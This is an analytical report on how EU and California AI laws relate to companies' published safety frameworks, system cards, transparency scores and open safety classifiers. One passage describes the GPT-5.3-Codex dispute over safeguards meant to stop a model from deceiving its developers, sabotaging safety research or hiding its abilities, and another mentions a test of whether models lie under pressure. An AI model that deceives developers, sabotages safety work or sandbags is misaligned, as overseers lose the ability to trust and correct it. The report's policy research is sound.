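In March 2025 the EU's experts published the third draft of the Code of Practice. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared each measure in the draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant text from at least five companies. The paper did not claim that those companies already complied, and a relevant sentence can fall well short of what a measure demands. Still, the drafters were mostly asking for things that some companies had already said they did.

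California took a similar route. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group to design another policy for the largest models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The later SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and lets them use an existing system card as their transparency report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

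Companies also pressed legislators to recognise work they were already doing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI lobbied against it and asked California to treat any developer that had signed the EU Code as compliant with the state's rules (OpenAI, 2025).

Regulation now also influences the safety frameworks that helped shape it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first proposed the responsible scaling policies that Anthropic and others adopted. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample for developers to copy, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own catalogue of what company policies have in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the process a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", which fits this history.

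The laws therefore do little to explain why the leading companies have these documents, but they may have affected what the documents contain and whether companies stand by them. When Anthropic welcomed SB 53 in December 2025, it said the law's main benefit was that companies could no longer "quietly" abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew.

### What changed between versions

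Zhu tested a similar claim by tracing 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. The other five developers had published only one numbered version. A commitment is any statement that a company will follow a practice, whether worded as "must" or only "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what happens after a given result.

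For each material change, Zhu asked what a person would learn from the company's own explanation of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, without comparing the two texts. Zhu classed the change as announced if that person would know which commitment had moved and in which direction. It was partly announced if the explanation named the commitment, or the type of commitment, without telling the reader what had happened to it. It was silent if the explanation did not point to it at all. Two rates follow:

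- Strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's February 2026 revision, for example, contained 21 material changes. Microsoft announced 3 of them in its changelog, partly announced 5 and omitted 13. The omission rate is 86% (18 of 21) on the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as omitted, and 62% (13 of 21) on the lenient measure, which does not.

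Eight of the 12 revisions came with an explanation. Across the 392 material changes in those eight, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. The other four were all xAI's, and Zhu found no explanation for any of them, so they have no rate.

| Revision | Date of later version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
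| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

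Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words but did not announce 58 of its 86 material changes. A marked-up copy would show a patient reader every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text, because a changelog that summarizes a whole section in one line omits many individual commitments. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

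Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu could trace from an older version of a framework to a newer one, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The frameworks also grew longer, adding 173 new commitments. If those are counted, the 230 make up just under half of all material changes.

Companies were less likely to fully announce weakened commitments than strengthened ones. On the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings went unannounced. None of the 23 weakenings in Google DeepMind's two revisions was fully announced. On the lenient measure, which counts partly announced changes as announced, the figures were 33% and 30%. Most of the gap therefore comes from partly announced changes, where companies mentioned the topic but did not say what had happened to the commitment.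 This was the case for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Zhu considers this pattern consistent with decoupling, but does not infer that anyone intended to hide the changes.

Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 dropped the number and the dates and compared progress with "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling research and government access by outsiders. The second version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned the difference. Meta was more open about a larger change. Its old framework barred the release of a model that reached its "high" risk level, and the changelog for the new one states that Meta may now deploy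 such a model with mitigations.

#### Before and after January 2026

The silent rate rose slightly after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, from 60% in the three earlier revisions to 67% in the five later ones. It should have fallen if the law's duty to publish reasons for a material change had made revisions easier to follow. The lenient rate also rose, from 23% to 35%. Splitting Zhu's figures instead at 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties began, gives a silent rate of 56% before and 68% after.

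These differences are too small and rest on too few revisions to show that the laws made matters worse. The two groups also have only two companies in common, Anthropic, which rose from 56% to 67%, and Google DeepMind, which fell from 75% to 48%. The duty to give reasons seems to have had no large, immediate effect on how much a reader can learn from a company's explanation.

Zhu thinks the laws require the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. The changelog required by the EU Code, which must describe how and why a framework changed, can be similarly general. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. Anthropic's redlined copy of version 3.1, which Zhu examined, supports this proposal. It showed all five material changes, while the company's two written summaries fully announced only three.

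The coding is the study's main weakness. Language models from Anthropic's Claude family did the first pass and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. An independent human check would have been especially useful because 165 of the 392 changes were to Anthropic's policies. The models agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had announced a change or only partly announced it. On that question, agreement for two further Claude models fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. After Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% in an earlier round of coding to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate and the tendency towards weakening are therefore more reliable than the lenient rate.

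A company can also weaken a promise without changing its current practice. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a commitment to pause development if the company could not put the required protections in place. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in use, and that a footnote in the older policy had allowed it to relax its standards if competitors did not match them. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement of what the company would do over a promise it was unlikely to keep. They also welcomed new reports, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses its overall level of risk, though these are still largely self-assessments.

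SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from abandoning the pause eight weeks after the law took effect, though Anthropic explained the decision at length.

### Separate documents for the law

One reason is that SB 53 may not apply to that policy. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and designated it as its framework for SB 53 and other regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) noted that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the opening of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes it as "our voluntary framework".

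OpenAI made the same division on 28 May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Using one document for both gives OpenAI much of what it asked California for in 2025, which was a single route to compliance in California and the EU.

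California's SB 53 almost certainly explains the wording of the new documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, and Zhu describes Anthropic's version as almost verbatim from the statute. OpenAI includes among the harms it covers those that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, the figures in SB 53. Its Preparedness Framework had set the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI retitled its Risk Management Framework a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

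The laws also seem to have widened the range of risks that companies cover. Anthropic's compliance framework covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 3.0 of its voluntary policy no longer covers, and cyber operations, which that version no longer mentions. In March 2026 Anthropic added provisional risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU Code requires a framework to address. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its new document covers harmful manipulation, though thinly. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor use after release.

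Some of the older policy's promises also moved. In version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to developing plans for auditing its security programme, and expected those audits to include sampling of its controls and regular tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 does not include that passage. Zhu found its nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, where Anthropic says more briefly that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic did not direct readers to that passage in its explanation of version 3.0.

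It is hard to say whether the move weakened the commitment. The new wording is less specific than the old audit plans, but those plans belonged to a policy that Anthropic now calls voluntary and that nobody can enforce. SB 53 requires the company to follow its compliance framework, and the attorney general can enforce that requirement, so the new commitment may be worth more despite having less detail.

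The two kinds of document are linked. Anthropic revised the compliance framework in June and July 2026, partly to match changes in its voluntary policy. In this case the company decided on its thresholds first and then updated the legal document. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had also removed the three earlier versions of the compliance framework from its website. Readers could see the company's own list of changes but could not check it against the old texts.

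In two other cases, a company weakened a commitment as it added legal language. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework. It now promises one every 12 months, and says in its changelog that it adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a yearly review, as Brookings notes, and the EU Code also sets 12 months. Both are minimums, so neither prevented Microsoft from keeping its stricter schedule. This is the most direct evidence in Zhu's collection that regulation changed a published commitment, because Microsoft itself cited regulation as the reason.

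xAI had said it would deploy a system only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In June 2026 it replaced that figure with "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a term from the EU Code, and no number. The same revision made 44 material changes, 24 of them weakenings. SB 53's duty to publish reasons had been in force for six months by then, so the absence of any explanation looks like a breach, unless xAI published its reasons somewhere that Zhu did not find.

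Meta's revision, by contrast, added 57 commitments, more than any other revision in the study. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, but it published the new framework three months after California's SB 53 took effect. The timing is consistent with a response to the law, but Meta may also have been catching up with competitors whose frameworks were more detailed.

### Late, missing and disputed system cards

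In 2025, several companies released major models without a system card or published the card late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August.

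No law set a deadline for publishing those system cards. Grok 4's card appeared 18 days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, but those duties did not require a public card. Critics had been complaining for weeks that the card was missing, which is an equally good explanation for the timing.

SB 53 would treat the three cases differently. It requires the transparency report by the day of deployment, so a delay like xAI's would be unlawful for a model above the law's computing threshold. The law does not count it as deployment when a developer gives access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company might try to use that exception for an "experimental" release like Google's. The computing power used in training, rather than OpenAI's own definition of a frontier model, would determine whether its reason for skipping a card was valid, although outsiders usually have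 only estimates of that figure.

In 2026, disputes concerned the contents of system cards more than whether the cards existed. Anthropic reports that it publishes a card or an addendum with each new model family. In February, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and the system card that OpenAI released with the model became part of the evidence.

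*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over one condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

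OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new system card. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

This defence has two weak points. First, OpenAI also said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, while the Midas Project pointed out that one of OpenAI's earlier, less capable models had already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. Second, a company that explains an ambiguous rule in the same document that announces a release has, in effect, interpreted the rule after deciding how to apply it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy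 group Encode, did not think the rule was ambiguous. In OpenAI's favour, it wrote that framework in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, and probably did not expect anyone to read each clause as a legal obligation.

Ten months later, the attorney general has not announced a case over the allegation, so it is still unknown whether a company can defend itself by citing vague wording in its own framework.

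OpenAI's new framework would make a similar complaint harder to bring. The company now names the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires it to follow. In it, OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory and says they may change substantially. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment". OpenAI may not have been reacting to the Midas Project, since Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary documents before anyone accused it of anything. But OpenAI also writes that the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework "together describe" its practices, which gives a prosecutor some basis for arguing that the Preparedness Framework still counts under SB 53.

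By August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought the request might be partly meant to hinder competitors.

How strict the current law becomes will depend heavily on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by lead writer Scott Singer and colleagues, examines SB 53 a year after its passage. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what the companies say. The report treats the level of detail required in a framework as one of the design choices California faces in implementing the law, and it concludes that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment to check companies' claims.

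## Comparisons across companies and model repositories

If legal pressure makes developers disclose more, companies that accept more of it should publish more than those that refuse it. This is hard to test because companies choose whether to sign a voluntary code, and one that already publishes a lot gives up little by signing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. A company earns a point only for information it makes public. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised the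 average score by almost ten points.

The average was 40.7, against 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The scores before and after this sharp fall aren't directly comparable. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers rewrote, split or merged the rest. They also made the criteria stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of training.

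The set of companies scored also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about six points, which is a third of the headline figure. Even that overstates the change, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. In 2025, reports written by companies averaged 54, compared with 25 for those the researchers compiled.

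Some companies did disclose less by any count. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but had stopped doing so by 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated classifiers enforced its usage rules, but its card for the later o3 model barely covered the subject. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Google's delay in documenting Gemini 2.5 drew scrutiny from British lawmakers. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were only months away at the time, so anticipation of the law did not prevent these cutbacks. The Act gave companies little reason to keep publishing this information, since most of what it requires goes to the AI Office in confidence.

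### Companies that signed the Code of Practice

Eight of the 13 companies signed the EU's Code, counting xAI, a partial signatory. They averaged 45.0 points, and the five non-signatories averaged 33.8.

The gap between signatories and non-signatories is weak evidence because it changes so much with how a single company is counted. Without IBM, the signatories' average drops to 37.9 and the gap shrinks to about four points. Also removing AI21 Labs, the top non-signatory, brings the gap back to 12. Treating xAI as a non-signatory widens the original gap to 19.

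The companies' customers account for the difference better than the Code does. Wan and colleagues class a developer as enterprise-focused if it offers direct programming access to its main model but no consumer app, as consumer-focused if it offers only the app, and as hybrid if it offers both. Splitting their scores by both business model and signature gives this:

| Business model | Average of signatories | Average of non-signatories |
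|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 68.7 (Amazon, IBM, Writer) | 66.0 (AI21 Labs) |
| Hybrid | 30.8 (Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI) | 29.0 (Alibaba, DeepSeek) |
| Consumer | None | 22.5 (Meta, Midjourney) |
| All | 45.0 | 33.8 |

Among companies with the same kind of customer, signatories lead non-signatories by less than three points. Most of the overall gap exists because three of the four enterprise-focused companies signed and neither of the consumer-focused ones did. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has good reason to ask how the developer trained and tested it. The table can't prove that customers cause the disclosure, because one of its cells contains only one company, but it removes most of the reason to credit the Code.

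The timing supports the same conclusion, since companies had prepared their reports for the Index before the Code appeared, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Wan and colleagues believe that the Code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, helped write the Code and had no obvious motive to play down its effect. Wan and colleagues do see the Code's influence on content. Google's safety framework, for example, now covers harmful manipulation, as the Code requires.

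The average also obscures Mistral's result. The Code allows companies to sign and still publish very little, and Mistral, which signed all of it, saw its score fall from 55 to 18, the lowest of any full signatory. Part of the fall came from the change in who wrote the report, and part from Mistral's choice of a closed flagship model instead of an open one. Mistral also lost all its points for explaining how it builds its models.

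Signatories scored higher on indicators directly related to safety. They averaged 2 out of 5 on risks and 2.5 on mitigations, compared with 1 and 0.8 for non-signatories. Excluding IBM narrows the lead on risks to about half a point, but the lead on mitigations remains clear. These scores also predate any likely effect of the Code, so the difference probably arose because companies with more safety work to describe were more willing to sign.

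*MÖVE* (2026), a later benchmark for the German public sector, used criteria from the Act to score 39 models on 21 documentation questions. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI initiative designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38. That is some evidence that developers who plan for the law document more. But the smaller Apertus 8B scored 32, only one point above a group that includes Meta's Llama 3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Those models scored the same even though Meta released Llama 3.2 almost a year before the Act's duties began and OpenAI released GPT-OSS a few days after.

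No 2026 edition of the Transparency Index had appeared by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025 and has no newer scores. The Transparency Index therefore has no scores from after SB 53 took effect or after the Commission gained its power to fine.

### What developers write on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face study does cover that period but measures something much narrower. Each model, dataset or demonstration app on the site is stored in a repository, usually with a "card" that describes it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected about 4.2 million cards from public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible, and searched them for mentions of the AI Act.

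They searched for "AI Act", "AIA", "Artificial Intelligence Act" and the regulation's number, 2024/1689, and found 2,000 cards. Two people labelled all the cards separately. Their agreement was 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches and has a maximum of 1. They discarded cards that weren't in English and many false matches, including material in Arosi, a language whose international code is "aia".

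That left 1,394 cards, or 0.033%. About 81% of them contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some owners declared that their model complied, and others told users in the EU that compliance was up to them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that these statements deal more with who is responsible than with how anyone complies. Many of the remaining cards were for compliance-checking tools or collections of legal texts, so the Act has prompted at least some development.

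Nine cards said that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner reasoned that the model was not a general-purpose model under the Act because its training had used less than 10^23 operations. That figure comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, and a model below it can still be subject to other duties, such as those on labelling AI output.

The search behind the 0.033% figure would miss a developer who published a training summary or a copyright policy without naming the Act, so the figure is not a compliance rate. Many repositories may have no duty to document anything under the Act, and open-source models without systemic risk have a partial exemption. The study also leaves out gated repositories, where users must accept terms before they can see the files, and some owners may have restricted access because of the Act. The low figure does show that developers have not made a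 habit of citing the Act. The study contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, for which statements of compliance are common.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise earlier audits of what the cards contain. Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards and found that fewer than half of models had one, and that owners rarely filled in the section on limitations. Mamirov and colleagues (2025) scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation list for high-risk systems and found that the cards usually included technical details but lacked most safety information. Kapitsaki (2026) found that only 3.47% of 11,682 popular dataset cards described their source data, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

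By September 2026, 66% of models had a card. This may be an improvement on Liang's figure, but the newer study checked only that a file existed, so a blank template would count. Among demonstration apps the share was 99.5%, because Hugging Face won't run an app without the settings in its card. This technical requirement doesn't improve the quality of the card's text.

### A model withdrawn ahead of the law

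The same study found a case where the Act seems to have reduced what was available. In a discussion on the site, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two open image generators, announced that they had "officially deprecated" both. They said they wanted to tidy up their range of models and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the AI Act in 2026.

The notice does not show how much each reason mattered. Both models dated from 2022, and a company might have retired them anyway once it had better ones to promote. Still, the owners named the law without any apparent need to, and their explanation is plausible because documenting an old model that earns little can cost more than dropping it.

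Researchers who count published models and cards can easily miss this kind of effect because they see only what remains. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found this case because someone had explained it in a comment. Withdrawing an open-weight model does less for safety than withdrawing a hosted product, since people who have already downloaded the files can keep using and sharing them.

### Safety frameworks against the standards of other industries

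In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored companies' promises rather than counting their disclosures. They compared 12 published frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. From that practice they drew 65 weighted criteria, such as whether a company states the most risk it will accept or has an internal auditor. A framework scores from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% if it never mentions it. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

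The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI had 33%, while Cohere came last with 8%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and almost none described a way to find kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the differences between companies matter more than how far each falls short of 100%. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion and found that a company adopting all of these existing practices would score 54%, three times the median. Some companies must therefore be leaving out commitments that a competitor has already found workable, although what suits one company may be expensive for another.

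The ranking doesn't match which companies signed the Code of Practice. Meta, which refused to sign, scored 21%, slightly above Google DeepMind at 20% and Microsoft and Amazon at 18%. Mistral signed, but the study lists it among six companies that promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit and had not published one. However, the ranking depends heavily on the scoring method. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted work outside the frameworks.

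Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, so the scores don't reflect good practices that a company left out of its document or detailed promises that it broke. They work, or worked, at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, the third-highest scorer at 24%. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

For Anthropic, they scored the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and left out the new compliance framework because they judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive. The results are best read as a record of what companies promised before SB 53 applied. Scoring the companies again with the same criteria would show whether their promises have since become firmer, if the legal documents were also included.

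### Promises to the White House

Governments can get safety commitments from companies without passing a law. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on safety, but no one monitored whether the companies kept them.

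Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Companies scored 53% on average, with scores ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Some wording, such as a promise to "protect children", was too vague to score easily, and the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their decisions.

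Companies did best where they had other reasons to act. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five reported safety evaluations. The Transparency Index found a similar pattern a year later. Of 13 companies, 12 published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

The average score for watermarking and similar marks was 92%, but companies that made no audio or images received those points automatically. The eight companies that made audio or images averaged 84%. Protection of model weights came last, with an average of 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its results. The two figures seem to differ because Palantir has a zero in the first and full marks in the second. Some companies may have had good security but reasonably kept quiet about it.

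The seven companies that signed the pledge in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better. The comparison of Code signatories has the same problem. The 53% average counts everything a company did that matched a promise, including what it would have done anyway, so it doesn't measure the pledge's effect.

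There is clearer evidence that outside scoring affects what companies disclose, because a new disclosure that follows a direct question is much better evidence of cause than a difference between two group averages. For the 2024 Transparency Index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each because researchers had asked for it. On security, Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence from 11 of 16 companies about protecting model weights. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Index described their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of these disclosures.

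Companies can decline researchers' requests for information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said it was too busy and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and neither reason would have excused them from a legal duty to report.

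### Separating the law from other causes

Comparing signatories with non-signatories can't measure the effect of the AI Act, because the Act binds both. At most, it can measure the additional effect of signing the Code. To do that, researchers would have to check whether the gap between the two groups grew beyond the 11 points that existed before the Code could have had much influence.

Comparing what the same company discloses on different subjects would be more informative. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but not how much energy or computing power they used. Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 indicators with the Commission's template for the training summary. On average, companies scored 15% on the properties of their training data and 26% on computing, which includes energy use. If the training data score rises sharply in the next edition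 and the computing score stays flat, the law will be the most likely explanation, because a general shift toward openness would probably raise both.

Copyright lawsuits complicate even this test, since they give companies a reason to disclose as little as possible about training data while the Act requires some disclosure. The test also works only where a law requires publication of one thing but not of a similar thing, so it can't be used for safety classifiers.

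## Why developers released open safety classifiers

No law requires a developer to publish a safety classifier, so these releases can't be compared with a legal deadline. The available evidence is who could use each classifier and on what terms, what reason the company gave for releasing it, and which laws applied at the time. A company might release a classifier because of legal pressure, or to support a model whose weights it has already published. It might also want to share the cost of moderation, improve its reputation, or respond to child-safety laws and lawsuits.

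### A free filter for paying customers

OpenAI launched its moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described a service that checks whether text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. OpenAI published a technical paper and its evaluation data, but kept the classifier on its own servers and did not license the weights. The AI Act was still a draft, and the DSA's first duties were a year away.

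OpenAI's stated reason was to spare developers the work of building and maintaining their own classifiers. The terms suggest a commercial reason too. OpenAI offered the free service only for content from its own API, and its content policy already prohibited all four categories the service covered. The service therefore helped paying customers follow OpenAI's rules. Markov and colleagues also expected it to let customers use AI with confidence in sensitive settings, such as education, where they otherwise could not. Legal pressure adds little to that explanation. OpenAI later extended the service to images and kept it free (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*).

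### Llama Guard and models that anyone can run

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter every request. Meta cannot do this for downloaded copies of Llama, because it cannot see what users type or what the model replies, as it explains in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. Anyone who builds a product on Llama has to do the filtering instead.

When Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, five months after Llama 2, it was already advising developers to check all inputs and outputs. *Announcing Purple Llama* (Meta, 2023) presents the classifier as a way to follow that advice and to "level the playing field" for developers. Meta built the classifier on the smallest version of Llama 2 and released it under its Llama licence, which allows most commercial use. *Llama Guard* (Inan et al., 2023) explains that users can change the categories of harm by rewriting the prompt. OpenAI offered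 a fuller version of this flexibility two years later.

Developers faced political pressure at the time but had no legal duty to release safety classifiers. The White House had urged companies to do more on safety and worried about the misuse of open models such as Llama 2, according to Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023). Meta had signed the White House's voluntary commitments that July. It cited them when it explained the cybersecurity tests it released alongside its classifier, Llama Guard, but not when it explained Llama Guard itself. Llama Guard would have done little to prevent deliberate misuse, since a person who wants harmful output can run Llama without the filter. It is more useful to a business that wants to keep its own chatbot from producing harmful output.

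*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) extended the series to conversations about images in November 2024. Llama Guard 4, which handles text and images in one model, followed in April 2025. Meta offers it to people "building with Llama" (*Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy*, 2025).

Meta released all of these classifiers before it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so the refusal cannot have affected them. But its record shows that a company can give classifiers away for years and still reject the EU's commitments. Meta more likely released them to support its open-weight model than out of a general willingness to comply.

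### Meta's licence and EU users

Meta's licence terms appear to keep its newer classifiers from developers in the EU. Under the Llama 4 use policy, reproduced in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, Meta withholds the rights to "any multimodal models included in Llama 4" from people who live in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page lists the Llama 4 licence among its terms. Meta's FAQ describes the same restriction for Llama 3.2, the family on which Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision. The FAQ does not mention Llama Guard by name, but it is fairly safe to infer that the restriction covers the classifiers.

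On that reading, the restriction depends on where the company is based. A Boston firm can build a moderation product on Llama Guard 4, have its own staff in Berlin develop it, and sell it there. A Berlin firm can buy that product but cannot download the classifier and adapt it. A separate EU company owned by the Boston firm cannot take part in the development. The restriction does not cover text-only versions of Llama Guard.

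Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama model in the EU. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes a spokesperson blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, citing Axios, reports more specifically that Meta feared penalties under EU privacy law. Regulators had said Meta might be breaking that law by training models on Facebook and Instagram data. The AI Act may therefore have had little to do with the decision.

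Meta's classifiers seem to have inherited the terms of the models they came from, and nothing suggests that Meta meant to withhold a safety tool. Still, this is the only release covered here in which a company's objection to EU regulation visibly changed who could use a classifier, and it reduced access.

### Google, Alibaba and Chinese content rules

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024, the month before the AI Act entered into force. Google said it wanted to give researchers a resource and help developers build better moderation. It built the classifier in three sizes on its open-weight model Gemma 2 and distributes it under its Gemma licence. *ShieldGemma* (2024) covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech, in both users' messages and models' replies. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) extended the series to images the following April.

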